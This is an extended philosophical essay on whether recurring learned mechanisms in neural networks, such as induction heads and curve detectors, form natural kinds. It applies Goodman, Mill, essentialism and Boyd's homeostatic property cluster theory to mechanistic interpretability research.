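# Whether recurring learned mechanisms such as induction heads form natural kinds

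## Recurring mechanisms in trained networks, and what is being asked about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the internals of trained neural networks to find out how they work. Researchers in this field keep finding the same mechanisms in different networks, though nobody designed them. Image classifiers of quite different designs have striped, edge-detecting filters in their first layer and curve detectors a few layers later. Language models of many sizes contain small components called induction heads, which help the model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

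In philosophy, a natural kind is a grouping that reflects structure in the world and therefore supports inference from some of its members to others. For example, a chemist who knows that a lump is gold can predict how it will behave in most acids without testing it. "Curve detector" and "induction head" may name natural kinds, or they may only be convenient labels for things that look alike. Which of these is true determines how much a researcher can assume about a model that nobody has examined yet.

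### What is inside a network

A neural network is a stack of layers made up of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function (often one that turns every negative sum into zero). Networks of the same shape differ only in their weights, which determine whether a network recognises dogs or outputs noise.

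A network's weights start at random values. Training repeatedly measures how wrong the network's predictions are on some examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that should reduce the error. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in this process, such as the starting weights, so two runs with the same design and data but different seeds produce networks with different weights. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture (the layout of units and connections), its initial weights and its training data.

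The classic architecture for images is the convolutional network. Its weights are arranged in small grids, such as five by five, called convolutional filters. The network slides each filter across the whole image and records how well each patch matches it.

Current language models use the transformer instead. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its attention heads carry information between positions in the text. At each token, a head divides a fixed amount of attention among that token and the ones before it, and brings in information from the tokens it attends to. Each layer has several heads, in an arbitrary order. Trott points out that if the third head in some layer of one model does a certain job, that is no reason to expect the third head in the same layer of another model to do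 it.

Researchers usually describe a network in terms of features rather than individual weights. Features are quantities the network computes from its input, such as the curvature of an edge in an image patch. A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a weighted combination of many. Single neurons are often poor units of description. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1, a much-studied image classifier, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A circuit is a subgraph of the network that carries out a computation, made up of features or components and the weights between them. The broader term "learned mechanism" covers any part, or set of connected parts, of a trained network whose organised activity performs an identifiable computation.

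Researchers check that a part of a network does what it seems to do by ablating it, which means removing it or blanking out its contribution, and seeing what the network can no longer do. The philosopher of science Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, includes this check in his test for whether part of a model represents a concept. The part has to become active when the concept is present, and removing or manipulating it has to change the role that the concept plays in the prediction. Many candidates become active as required, but removing them has little effect. Freiesleben cites work on units that seemed to detect particular objects, where removing them reduced the network's performance on the class in question by only around 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

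### The three candidates

Gabor-like filters appear in the first layer of vision models. Each one looks like a patch of stripes that fades towards its borders along a bell-shaped curve, and responds to an edge or grating of one orientation and scale. Hardly anyone disputes that these filters recur.

Curve detectors are units in vision models that respond to curves of a particular orientation and range of radii. In InceptionV1, they form a family whose members are tuned to different orientations and together cover all 360 degrees. The network builds them mainly from line detectors and cruder curve detectors in earlier layers.

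An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a novel has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, the head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". It depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the preceding token.

### Universality and the "periodic table"

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known statement of the idea that such mechanisms recur for a reason. Six researchers then at OpenAI published the essay in March 2020. It makes three claims: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and people can study and understand them; weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study and understand; and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The essay calls the third claim universality.

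They described all three claims as speculative. They modeled them on a set of claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, and noted that his third, on how cells form, had turned out to be badly wrong.

They argued for universality partly from continuity. Researchers widely accept that vision models trained on natural images learn Gabor filters in the first layer. If later layers also contain meaningful features, they saw no reason for recurrence to stop at the first. And if the same features form in several layers, one would expect them to connect in the same ways. Their direct evidence was two families of low-level features: curve detectors, and detectors of a boundary between fine and coarse texture. They had seen both in four image classifiers of different design (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and in models trained on photographs of places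 instead of ImageNet, the usual collection of labelled objects.

Olah and colleagues rightly called this evidence "anecdotal". They said better evidence would require carefully characterising several features and showing that those same features, not merely correlated ones, form in many models. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on many of the same pictures, but they are importantly different features. Researchers would then have to show that the same pattern of weights links the features in each model. Finding curve-detecting units in four networks falls some way short of this standard.

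In their view, the kind of research that makes sense depends on the answer. If universality were true in the strongest sense, one could imagine filling in a "periodic table of visual features" across models. If it were mostly false, one would have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and hope that these stop changing every year. They compared this case to a biology in which every species had cells with completely different organelles, so that there would be little point in studying cells in general. There are also intermediate possibilities, in which some lessons transfer and others have to be learned from scratch.

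They did not think work on circuits would be completely doomed if universality were false. A later review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), is more pessimistic. It argues that without universality, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, since each network could have its own procedure for the same task. That seems too strong in principle, because a patient person can take one network apart whether or not any other network resembles it. But they could no longer hope to reuse the result, and since developers replace their models every few months, that might be almost as bad in practice.

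In a 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues compared a catalogue of recurring visual features to the periodic table. This comparison implies more than recurrence, because an element's place in the periodic table gives chemists good reason to expect a whole set of further properties. The essay does not show that a feature's place in a table of visual features would support similar predictions.

The hypothesis also does not define "analogous". *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) calls it a useful heuristic that lacks an operational specification, and *What, Where, and How* (2026) suggests that whether circuits are analogous may not have a simple yes-or-no answer. That study compared two models of computer code and found circuits for the same concepts in both, but the models processed those concepts at different depths, and the circuits built up differently over the layers. The study covers only two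 models and cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of data or starting weights. Still, it is a concrete example of circuits that share one property across models but differ in others.

### Three questions that sound alike

Natural kinds already come up in writing about neural networks, mostly in connection with other questions.

Freiesleben asks what networks learn about the world, so the natural kinds in his question are things like gold, not parts of the network. A classifier trained to sort photographs of minerals might represent gold, which is usually considered a kind regardless of human interests, or it might rely on a texture that happens to go with gold in the pictures. He finds evidence pointing both ways. Features learned for one task are often useful in another, so they must capture something robust. But a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can make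 a network classify a panda as a gibbon, so it must be using cues that people don't use. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and he leaves open how to get them to learn natural kinds, "given they exist".

A separate question is whether all capable learners end up with the same concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use "Universality of Learned Concepts" for the thesis that at sufficient scale all neural systems develop universal concepts and mechanisms, perhaps only if they share an environment or a task. They cite the philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi's *Natural Kinds* (2023) among several theories that, as they read them, argue for some form of the thesis. The connection is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own. It is appealing because, if the world is already divided into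 kinds, any good enough learner should arrive at the same divisions. But a theory about which scientific categories are real implies nothing about networks without a further premise about how networks learn.

The question is whether parts of the networks themselves form natural kinds, such as whether ten induction heads from ten models form a kind as ten samples of gold do. The answer does not depend on what the heads respond to, which is repetition in text and is not a natural kind. Similarly, a network might learn to pick out footwear under $100, an artificial category, using first-layer filters that do belong to a natural kind.

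Convergence is closer to the question of natural kinds, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi include mechanisms as well as concepts, but it is still a separate question. Something can recur in every network without forming a natural kind. Every network has a largest weight, for example, but knowing that a number is the largest weight supports hardly any further conclusion about it. A natural kind also doesn't have to be widespread, since gold is one even though most rocks contain almost none.

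Very little published work addresses the question in this form. The philosopher Richard Boyd held that a kind is a family of properties that occur together for causal reasons. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) applies his account to AI, but only to whole systems and the abilities that might make up general intelligence. Philosophers developed their theories of kinds by studying elements, species and psychiatric conditions, so applying those theories to attention heads is a further step for which those philosophers are not responsible.

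### Man-made members

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains that "natural" describes the grouping, not the origin of its members, so the fact that a trained network is manufactured doesn't rule out finding natural kinds in it. Its example is the synthetic elements, which physicists make in a laboratory. The atoms of each such element share a nuclear charge, and their chemistry depends on that charge just as it does for iron. "Footwear under $100" is not a natural kind, but this is because the grouping reflects somebody's budget more than the properties of the shoes, not because shoes are manufactured.

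Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe interpretability as a natural science of artificial objects, because researchers study a trained network much as they would an organism, by observing it and intervening on it. They can see every weight but still don't know how the network works.

A mechanism can belong to a natural kind even if someone designed it deliberately. Olah and colleagues set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their understanding of the learned one, and the copy behaved much like the original. If curve detectors form a natural kind, the copy's origin alone would not exclude it. A harder problem is that engineers choose the architecture and the data, so the same mechanisms may recur because engineers share habits. This problem concerns how far the grouping extends, and resolving it requires evidence about causes.

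### The two inferences

Suppose someone studying an unfamiliar language model finds a head that, at each repeated token, attends to whatever followed that token last time. Can they conclude, before checking, that the head raises the probability of the token it attends to, that it depends on the output of an earlier head, and that ablating it would damage the model's ability to continue repeated text? They would be inferring a mechanism's other properties from one of its properties, as a chemist does with gold. This inference requires the properties to be projectible, meaning that observed instances give reason to expect them in unobserved ones.

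Another question is whether researchers can expect to find induction heads in a model nobody has examined, given that they have found them in every language model of a certain sort that they have examined. The comparison with gold doesn't help here, because finding gold in ten rocks is a poor reason to expect it in an eleventh from somewhere else. The answer depends on the reference class, the set of models over which the claim is meant to hold. Trott asks which other models are likely to have a circuit that researchers identify in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and what would justify saying so.

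His own experiment supports only a modest answer. He took four sizes of Pythia, a family of small open language models, with nine random seeds of each and the same training data throughout, and looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. This attention pattern emerged at about the same stage of training in every run, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but the heads' location within the network varied considerably more. He measured only where the heads direct their attention, which he acknowledges is not enough to establish what they do. Pythia models that differ only in their seed are also about as similar as separately trained models can be. The 36 runs therefore give little basis for predicting what would happen in a system of another design that is a hundred times the size and trained on data its developer keeps secret.

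## Which groupings support inference to new cases

### Green, grue and kinds

Finding a property in every case so far isn't always a reason to expect it in the next one. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and somebody observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. If each observed case of a generalisation supports it, these emeralds support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are grue, any emerald still undiscovered on that date is blue. Nobody believes this, yet the two arguments have the same form, so the difference must lie in the predicates. Goodman called predicates such as "green" projectible because, unlike "grue", they support inference to new cases.

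Goodman's explanation was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it successfully in many predictions. In a passage quoted in *Natural Kinds and Projectible Predicates*, he suggests that entrenchment might also help to tell genuine kinds from artificial ones. Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, linked projectibility to kinds more directly and applied the link to a second puzzle, devised by the philosopher Carl Hempel. A black raven supports "all ravens are black". That statement is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green leaf seems to support it too. Quine answered that ravens form a kind and non-ravens don't, so the leaf supports neither statement.

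Kinds only help with inference to new cases if there is some way to recognise them. Quine relied on similarity, a notion he distrusted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that people have an innate sense of similarity, which works because natural selection shaped it. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he adds that science gradually replaces this sense with standards drawn from its own theories. In chemistry, for instance, two molecules match if they contain atoms of the same elements connected in the same way. Slater and Borghini, in *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, quote the philosopher Ian Hacking's complaint that "projectibility" merely names a feature nobody has analysed. Hacking is right if kinds are just whatever projectible predicates pick out. The chemical standard does better, because a chemist can check whether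 two molecules match before knowing which predictions about them will succeed.

Some of these answers don't carry over well to parts of neural networks. Natural selection didn't shape our ability to sort attention heads, and the term "induction head" is only a few years old, so it has had little time to become entrenched. The chemical standard is more promising. Applying it here would mean comparing circuits by their components and the pattern of weights between them, which is close to what Olah and colleagues asked for in 2020.

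### Head 5 of layer 5

Networks also have properties that don't project, such as a head's position within its layer. Suppose that head 5 of layer 5 in some language model is an induction head. The heads in a layer run in parallel and the network adds up their outputs, so their order makes no difference. Swapping all the weights of heads 5 and 9 would leave the model's output the same for every input, although "head 5 of layer 5" would now refer to what used to be head 9. Training also starts every head in a layer with random weights drawn from the same distribution, so in a new run no position is more likely than another to end up with an induction head.

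Khalidi gives a similar example from chemistry, the atoms of all elements whose English names start with "b". Boron and bromine belong to this group because of their labels, and a head's number is also a label.

Even so, "is head 5 of layer 5" does project in one setting. If a developer lightly fine-tunes a trained model, its induction head will probably stay where it was. So whether a predicate projects depends on the reference class, and this one may project only among the descendants of a single model. Layer numbers are less arbitrary than head numbers, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. "Is an induction head" mentions no position, so it could project across separately trained models, but whether it does is an empirical question.

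### Mill's white things

A property can be real without marking out a kind. John Stuart Mill's example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was white things. Snow, chalk and milk share a colour, but we can infer little else about a thing from its being white. Mill contrasted such classes with "real Kinds", such as phosphorus, whose members share a great many properties beyond the ones people use to recognise them. He thought investigators would never finish discovering these further properties.

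Mill's idea can be turned into a test for learned mechanisms, although he did not propose this use himself. The test is how many further properties researchers can predict, in models they haven't yet examined, from the property they use to identify a mechanism.

A count of these properties should exclude any that follow from the definition. For example, the weights of a first-layer filter determine how strongly it responds to any image patch. If researchers identify a Gabor-like filter by the shape of its weights, they can calculate that it responds to edges of a particular orientation, so this response is not a discovery about the kind. A prediction about how the next layer uses the filter would count.

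The property should also be more common among members of the proposed kind than among comparable parts of the network. Every attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among the available tokens, so finding that induction heads do this doesn't support grouping them as a kind. Removing an induction head may well damage the model's predictions, but removing some other head may too, so the useful comparison is between the two effects on repeated text. Measurements that overlap heavily shouldn't count as separate evidence, such as whether a head raises the probability of the token that followed the current one earlier in the text and whether it improves prediction of repeated passages.

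A network's largest weight scores close to zero on this test. Induction heads could score much higher if their attention pattern predicts their other properties. If they score somewhere in the middle, the useful result would be a list of which properties transfer.

### Sampling models and dissecting them

Mill wondered why one instance is sometimes enough to establish a generalisation, while in other cases many instances are not. Stemmer (2007) argues that David Hume's account of induction already contained the answer. The philosopher of science Peter Godfrey-Smith takes a different approach, arguing in *Induction, Samples, and Kinds* that two forms of inference from observed to unobserved cases can be justified, and that neither is what philosophers usually call "induction".

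One form is inference from a sample. A pollster who asks a thousand randomly chosen voters about a tax can estimate what the whole electorate thinks. This works because the sample is large and random, whether or not voters form a natural kind. In Slater and Borghini's summary, this form also rules out the "grue" inference because of a selection effect. The emeralds in the sample are grue only because somebody has observed them, so sampling produced the property that the inference would extend to the rest.

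The other form of inference relies on kinds. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of a new compound will expect the next sample to melt at the same temperature, because the melting point depends on the compound's structure, which every sample shares. If one case is enough to establish such a dependence, the number of cases is in principle irrelevant.

A researcher who finds a circuit in one model and expects it in another must be assuming some dependence between the models, usually without saying so, because a sample of one is too small to support the expectation. If a fraction p of models lack the circuit, the chance that n randomly chosen models all have it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Even if p were 0.95, a single randomly chosen model would have the circuit one time in twenty, so finding it in one model rules out very little.

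Researchers can show that a behaviour depends on a circuit's wiring by taking the circuit apart, ablating its pieces, or rebuilding it by hand, as Olah and colleagues did with curve detectors. This supports the first of the inferences set out earlier, from some of a mechanism's properties to its others, in any model with the same wiring. It gives no reason to think that another model will have that wiring. To expect that, one needs evidence that the circuit depends on something the two models share, such as their architecture, training data or objective, and dissecting a finished network cannot provide this evidence.

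Replication across random seeds is a case of sampling, since seeds are arbitrary numbers and any nine are about as good as any other nine. In Trott's experiment with Pythia models, the previous-token attention pattern appeared in all nine runs of each size. By the formula above, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 28% of seeds would fail to produce it at a given size. But that conclusion covers only Pythia models of that size. Researchers choose models partly because they are small and openly available, which may well affect what they find, so an inference to a large commercial model must again rely on a dependence.

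Only some of a sample's properties generalize to new samples. Every piece of pure copper conducts electricity, but the shape of one lump doesn't predict the shape of the next. Chemists know which properties generalize because they have a theory of copper. Researchers have yet to do much of this sorting for attention heads, though Trott's results suggest that a head's exact location is more like a lump's shape than its conductivity.

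### Essences

Essentialism tries to explain why some properties can be inferred so reliably in new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia defines an essence as a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for membership of a kind. John Locke distinguished the features people use to sort things, such as gold's colour and softness, from the hidden constitution that underlies them, but he doubted that anyone could discover that constitution.

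In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that science can discover the essences of natural kinds. In Kripke's view, people used "water" to name a particular stuff, whatever it turned out to be, rather than anything clear and drinkable. When chemists found that this stuff was H₂O, they discovered its essence. Brian Ellis later added a theory of laws, on which a kind's essence consists of dispositions to behave in certain ways, and laws of nature describe how those dispositions operate. In *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited*, Sankey builds on Ellis to explain why induction is reliable. He argues that unobserved members of a kind behave like observed ones because they have the same essential properties.

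The chemical elements are the model case. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every copper atom has 29 protons in its nucleus and 29 electrons around it, one of which is alone in the outer shell. In solid copper, these outer electrons move freely among the atoms and can carry a current. The number of protons therefore determines what is copper and also explains why copper conducts. But it doesn't settle every property of a material, since diamond and graphite are both carbon and only graphite conducts well. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records doubts about whether even the elements qualify as kinds if membership requires an essence. Still, the elements fit the theory better than any other example.

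### Looking for the essence of an induction head

Induction heads would be a natural kind in the way copper is only if they all shared an intrinsic property that nothing else had and that explained their other properties.

Heads can't be grouped by their exact weights, because two separately trained heads have different weights throughout, and even a single head's weights are partly arbitrary. In the plain form of attention, how much position i attends to position j depends on the score xᵢᵀ Q ᵀ K xⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at the two positions and Q and K are weight matrices. Replacing Q and K with RQ and RK, where R is any rotation, leaves the score unchanged because RᵀR is the identity, so infinitely many different weight matrices give the same head.

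The attention pattern is not much better as a candidate for the essence of induction heads. Researchers use it to identify the heads, much as people use colour to identify gold. The pattern also isn't intrinsic to the head. An induction head would stop working if it were moved to a network with no suitable head in an earlier layer, whereas a copper atom has 29 protons wherever it is. An essentialist could respond by treating the whole circuit, including the earlier head, as the member of the kind.

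The essentialist's best candidate for an essence is the abstract algorithm that the circuit carries out, which finds the current token earlier in the text and favours whatever followed it. Two networks can carry out this algorithm with entirely different weights. The algorithm accounts for the attention pattern, the rise in probability, and the head's dependence on an earlier part of the network. To match "Mrs" with the earlier "Mrs Dalloway", the head has to find, at the position of "Dalloway", a record that the previous token was "Mrs". An earlier part of the network has to put that record there, because the token "Dalloway" doesn't carry it. If two heads with similar attention patterns turned out to run different algorithms, the essentialist could say that "induction head" had been like "jade", one name for two distinct minerals.

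But part of that explanation comes from the architecture. A short computer program can run the same algorithm without attention heads or a helper in an earlier layer. If the program belongs to the kind, membership no longer predicts most of the properties that made induction heads interesting, and the kind does worse on Mill's test. If the essence is instead "this algorithm, run by attention heads in a transformer", membership predicts those properties again, but the essence now includes an engineered architecture. That may be acceptable, since synthetic elements show that kinds can have man-made members, but this essence is much less simple than the number of protons.

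Graded cases are a more serious problem. Ellis requires that there be no smooth transition between natural kinds, because if there were, people would have to choose where to draw the border. Chemical elements meet this requirement because every atom has a whole number of protons. A model's weights, however, vary continuously. Training turns a random head into an induction head through many small adjustments, and the algorithm need not appear suddenly at any step. Trained models also contain heads that only partly fit the description of an induction head, or that also perform other functions.

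An essentialist could answer that these heads are mixtures, like alloys. Gold and copper can be mixed in any proportion, but each atom is still either gold or copper. That would be a good reply if researchers could split a mixed head into parts that each run one algorithm completely or not at all. Without such parts, a head that does 60% of the job has no clear status, and any cut-off is the researcher's choice. Strict essentialism therefore seems unlikely to work as a general account of learned mechanisms.

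Induction heads fail Ellis's test, but so do some kinds that support inference. Biologists have trouble finding a genetic property that all tigers and only tigers share, and a tiger may lack stripes, yet knowing that an animal is a tiger supports many inferences about it. Cases like this led Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, to define many kinds by clusters of properties that occur together for causal reasons, without requiring an essence.

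## Natural kinds as clusters of properties held together by causes

### Boyd's definition

Boyd called kinds whose properties are held together by causes "homeostatic property clusters". Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady, and Boyd borrowed the word for whatever keeps a set of properties together. Serpico and Guala (2025), in *Natural Kinds as Homeorhetic Dynamic Systems*, call the cluster view the most prominent account that does without necessary and sufficient conditions.

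The definition starts with a family of properties that often occur together. Their co-occurrence must be contingent, meaning that neither logic nor the meaning of the words guarantees it. A figure with three straight sides always has three angles, but geometry guarantees this, so we learn nothing about causes from it. Tigers tend to have stripes and to live alone, and this pairing is contingent, since zebras have stripes but live in herds.

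Something also has to cause the properties to occur together. Some of them may make the others more likely, an underlying process may maintain them all, or both may be true. If neither is true, the cluster is a coincidence and gives no reason to expect the same combination in the next case.

A member of a kind doesn't need every property in the cluster. In *When Traditional Essentialism Fails*, Wilson, Barker and Brigandt imagine a kind with ten typical properties, a to j. An individual with only a, c, e and g and another with only b, d, f and h could both belong to the kind, even though they share none of these properties. An individual with only g, h, i and j might not belong, although it shares a property with each of the others. All three have four of the properties, so counting can't settle which individuals belong. One has to know how the properties depend on each other and how much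 of that structure remains when some are missing.

This makes the account flexible but hard to apply to things whose causes nobody has worked out. Suppose one attention head has the attention pattern of an induction head but hardly affects the output, while another raises the right probabilities but has a much more diffuse attention pattern. Until researchers know what produces these properties, they can't use Boyd's definition to decide whether both are induction heads.

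Some borderline cases cannot be settled even when all the facts are known. Boyd accepted this and thought that an artificially sharp boundary would misdescribe the kind. A head that does 60% of an induction head's job is a serious problem for strict essentialism, but on Boyd's account it can be a borderline member.

Boyd was partly answering Hacking, who had written that what puts things into a family of this sort is "not nature but people in concert". Boyd replied that in many cluster kinds, causes hold the properties together, whatever people decide. Researchers still have to find out by investigation which properties and causes count towards membership, and how heavily.

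### Fitting categories to causes

According to Boyd's accommodation thesis, kinds of this sort are worth having because people can only succeed at induction and explanation if they fit their categories to the causal structure of the world. In Boyd's example, biologists use "gene" to explain and predict, so its definition has to follow what they discover, whereas convention can define "fish fork" because hardly anyone uses it to predict anything. Being legally married in New York State is a mixed case, because the legal definition involves consent, which matters to psychological explanation, as well as fairly arbitrary rules about who counts as clergy.

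The label "head 5 of layer 5" is much like "fish fork", in that researchers need it only to find the same head again. The term "induction head" has to do more than identify heads if researchers want to use it to predict anything about an unfamiliar model.

The thesis also suggests an answer to Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Boyd argued that scientists always rely on background theories when they judge whether a generalisation is projectible, and may revise the judgement when those theories change. Chemists know that traces of metals such as chromium make emeralds green, and nothing they know connects the metal in an emerald to the date someone first looks at it. "Green" therefore fits the causal structure, unlike "grue". This answer seems better than Goodman's appeal to entrenchment, since even a term as new as "induction head" could fit the causal structure. But on this account, researchers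 who have no idea what produces a circuit have little basis for judging which of its properties will project.

### Species and stem cells

Boyd's main example was biological species. The members of a species tend to share features of anatomy, physiology and behaviour. Wilson and colleagues name several causes that keep these features together: descent from a founding population, interbreeding, life in the same ecological niche, and shared limits on how the organisms can develop. The most important cause may differ between species. Asexual organisms, for example, don't interbreed, so other causes must keep their features together.

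Properties in a cluster can favour each other, as interbreeding and genetic similarity do. Interbreeding spreads common genes and useful new ones through a population, and tends to suppress unusual genes that are incompatible with the common ones. This makes the members genetically more alike. Genetic similarity in turn helps produce compatible mating behaviour and fertile offspring, which make further interbreeding possible.

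Species also have vague boundaries because new species form through populations that are intermediate between the old species and the new one. A rule that assigned every such population to one species or the other would hide the variation that evolution depends on.

The properties in the cluster may also change over time. Wilson and colleagues quote Arnold Kluge's objection that anything "homeostatic" cannot, by definition, evolve. They answer that interbreeding spreads new traits through a species, so the process that holds the species together also lets it change as a unit. Similarly, if developers gradually changed how attention works, the typical properties of induction heads might change too, and researchers would not have to declare a new kind with every design.

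Stem cells are a closer parallel to attention heads. They can keep renewing themselves and give rise to several types of cell, but biologists have had trouble finding an internal property they all share. Wilson and colleagues describe several studies that each found a large set of genes more active in stem cells than in some specialised cells. Three of these sets had only one gene in common. Surrounding cells and chemicals partly determine whether a cell is a stem cell, and in experimental environments neural stem cells have produced skeletal muscle. The abilities to self-renew and produce other types of cell also fade gradually over a series of cell divisions, so there is no sharp point at which a cell stops being a stem cell.

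Separately trained induction heads likewise have different weights, depend on other parts of the network and come in degrees. They could still form a homeostatic property cluster, but to show that they do, researchers would need to find what causes their properties to cluster.

Wilson and colleagues also separate causally basic properties, from which many others follow, from surface properties, which are mostly useful for diagnosis. Stripes help people recognise a tiger, but ancestry and interbreeding do more to explain why tigers have so much in common. By this standard, an induction head's attention pattern is probably a surface property. It is still worth measuring, because a surface property can be an easily measured sign of something more basic.

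### Two things called "mechanism"

Boyd called the cause that keeps a cluster together a "homeostatic mechanism". The term is confusing here because interpretability researchers use "mechanism" for the circuits themselves, such as induction heads. Each induction head is a member of the proposed kind, as a tiger is a member of its species. Whatever keeps the properties of induction heads together is something else, and "sustaining cause" is a clearer name for it.

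According to Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, nobody has fully clarified the term "homeostatic mechanism". For Boyd, such a mechanism could be internal or external to the thing and involve one cause or several. Some later philosophers adopted a strict sense, in which a mechanism consists of parts and activities organised so that they do something together that the parts could not do alone. Carl Craver, one of these philosophers, objected that where a mechanism begins and ends then depends partly on researchers' interests. Khalidi prefers to treat "homeostatic mechanism" as a metaphor and to talk about causal processes in general.

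The looser reading of "mechanism" suits neural networks better, because a statistical regularity in the training data might cause induction circuits to recur. Such a regularity is not a mechanism in the strict sense, though the circuit itself is. "Homeostatic" also describes a finished network only loosely, because its weights stay fixed and no process has to keep adjusting them to hold the circuit together.

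### Inside one model and across training runs

An induction head's properties might occur together because of causes inside the trained model. The wiring that lets the head match a second "Mrs" with the record left at "Dalloway" explains its attention pattern and its effect on the output. It also explains why ablating the head would harm the model's predictions on repeated text, unless other heads can do the same thing.

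The wiring doesn't explain why training would produce this circuit again from different random weights. The cluster must recur because of another sustaining cause that the training runs share. In the terminology that Onishi and Serpico take from Craver, the wiring would be a constitutive mechanism, and the process that produced it would be an etiological one.

The wiring that holds a circuit's properties together can exist without a training process that makes the behaviour recur, and vice versa. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, and the copy's wiring held its properties together although no training process had produced it. Conversely, every training run might favour copying repeated text while the networks used quite different circuits to do it. The behaviour would then recur, but knowing how it worked in one network would be a poor guide to how it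 worked in the next.

### What holds the symptoms of a disease together

*Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* (de Canson, 2026) applies Boyd's account to medicine. It claims that if individual diseases are natural kinds, they are homeostatic property clusters. A disease's symptoms, test results, response to treatment and likely course tend to go together because one underlying mechanism produces them.

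The main example is multiple sclerosis. Immune cells called T cells attack myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells. The damage leaves plaques and impairs the signals the nerves carry. A plaque on the optic nerve can cause loss of vision, and plaques show up as lesions on a brain scan. Because the immune system drives the disease, many patients respond well to drugs that dampen the immune response. Disability increases as patients lose more myelin.

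De Canson separates this mechanism from the disease's history. Smoking may cause lung cancer in one person and coronary heart disease in another, so a shared history does not make two illnesses the same disease. The uncontrolled division of lung cells underlies lung cancer throughout its course, unlike a failure of the immune system, which may let the cancer start.

De Canson's disease mechanism therefore corresponds to the wiring inside one trained model. In multiple sclerosis, it explains why vision loss, lesions and a response to certain drugs occur together in a patient, but not why T cells began attacking that patient's myelin or why new patients keep developing the disease. A doctor can use the mechanism to predict how a diagnosed patient's illness will progress, but would need other evidence to estimate how common the disease is in an unsurveyed town.

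These predictions can be useful without being complete. De Canson acknowledges that patients with the same form of multiple sclerosis may respond differently to a treatment, and that nobody yet understands how the disease causes fatigue. A weaker supporting argument is that when medical researchers find a group of symptoms that occur together, they assume an underlying mechanism and look for it. This shows that the assumption guides research, but not that it is always true. The same is true when interpretability researchers see a similar attention pattern in two models and start looking for a shared circuit.

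### An argument for expecting a known circuit in a new model

Boyd's account can be turned into an argument about neural networks, though he did not make this argument himself. Neither Wilson and colleagues nor de Canson discusses neural networks.

1. Certain properties of learned mechanisms cluster across networks.
2. A common cause sustains the clustering.
3. That cause also operates in the unexamined network.

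Therefore, researchers can expect the cluster in the unexamined network.

The relevant cause depends on what researchers already know about the network. If they have found a head with the right attention pattern, it is the wiring behind that pattern. If they haven't looked inside the network, they need a cause that operates across training runs.

Measurement could refute the claim that the properties cluster. Suppose researchers ablate 1,000 attention heads from many models, one at a time, and 20 of the heads have the induction pattern. Ablation damages the prediction of repeated text for 15 of those 20 (75%) and for 49 of the other 980 (5%), so these two properties cluster. If the rates were about the same, the claim would be false for this pair.

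If researchers call something an induction head only after confirming that it has both properties, they will find a perfect correlation between those properties no matter what the heads are like. They should select heads by one property and then measure the others, both in those heads and in heads that lack the first property. Some labels fail this sort of test, such as De Canson's example of "fever of unknown origin", which doctors apply to patients who share only a symptom.

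The claim that the properties have a common cause is harder to test. Researchers could train networks with and without a suspected cause and see whether the cluster disappears. If induction heads still formed in a model trained on text without repetition, repetition would not be necessary for them, but something else might still be the common cause. The claim would be false if the properties had separate causes that happened to coincide in the networks studied so far. Changing one of those causes could then split the cluster, perhaps leaving the attention pattern without its usual effect on the output. The claim would also be false if unrelated causes produced the same cluster in different groups of networks, since results from one group would then be weak evidence about another.

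A common cause may also support only narrow predictions. If ten models are fine-tuned versions of one parent, they may have the same induction heads because they inherited them. Descent is a sustaining cause, as it is for species, but it only supports predictions about other descendants of that parent. Some philosophers, such as Slater (2015) in *Natural Kindness*, don't require natural kinds to have a sustaining cause, so showing that induction heads lack one would not by itself show that they aren't a natural kind.

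Successes in other networks, however many, cannot by themselves show that the cause operates in the new one. Boyd makes a similar point about Locke and chemical substances. Even if every observed sample of a substance has some power because of its microstructure, we have no basis for even guessing that other samples have that power unless we have reason to think their microstructure is similar.

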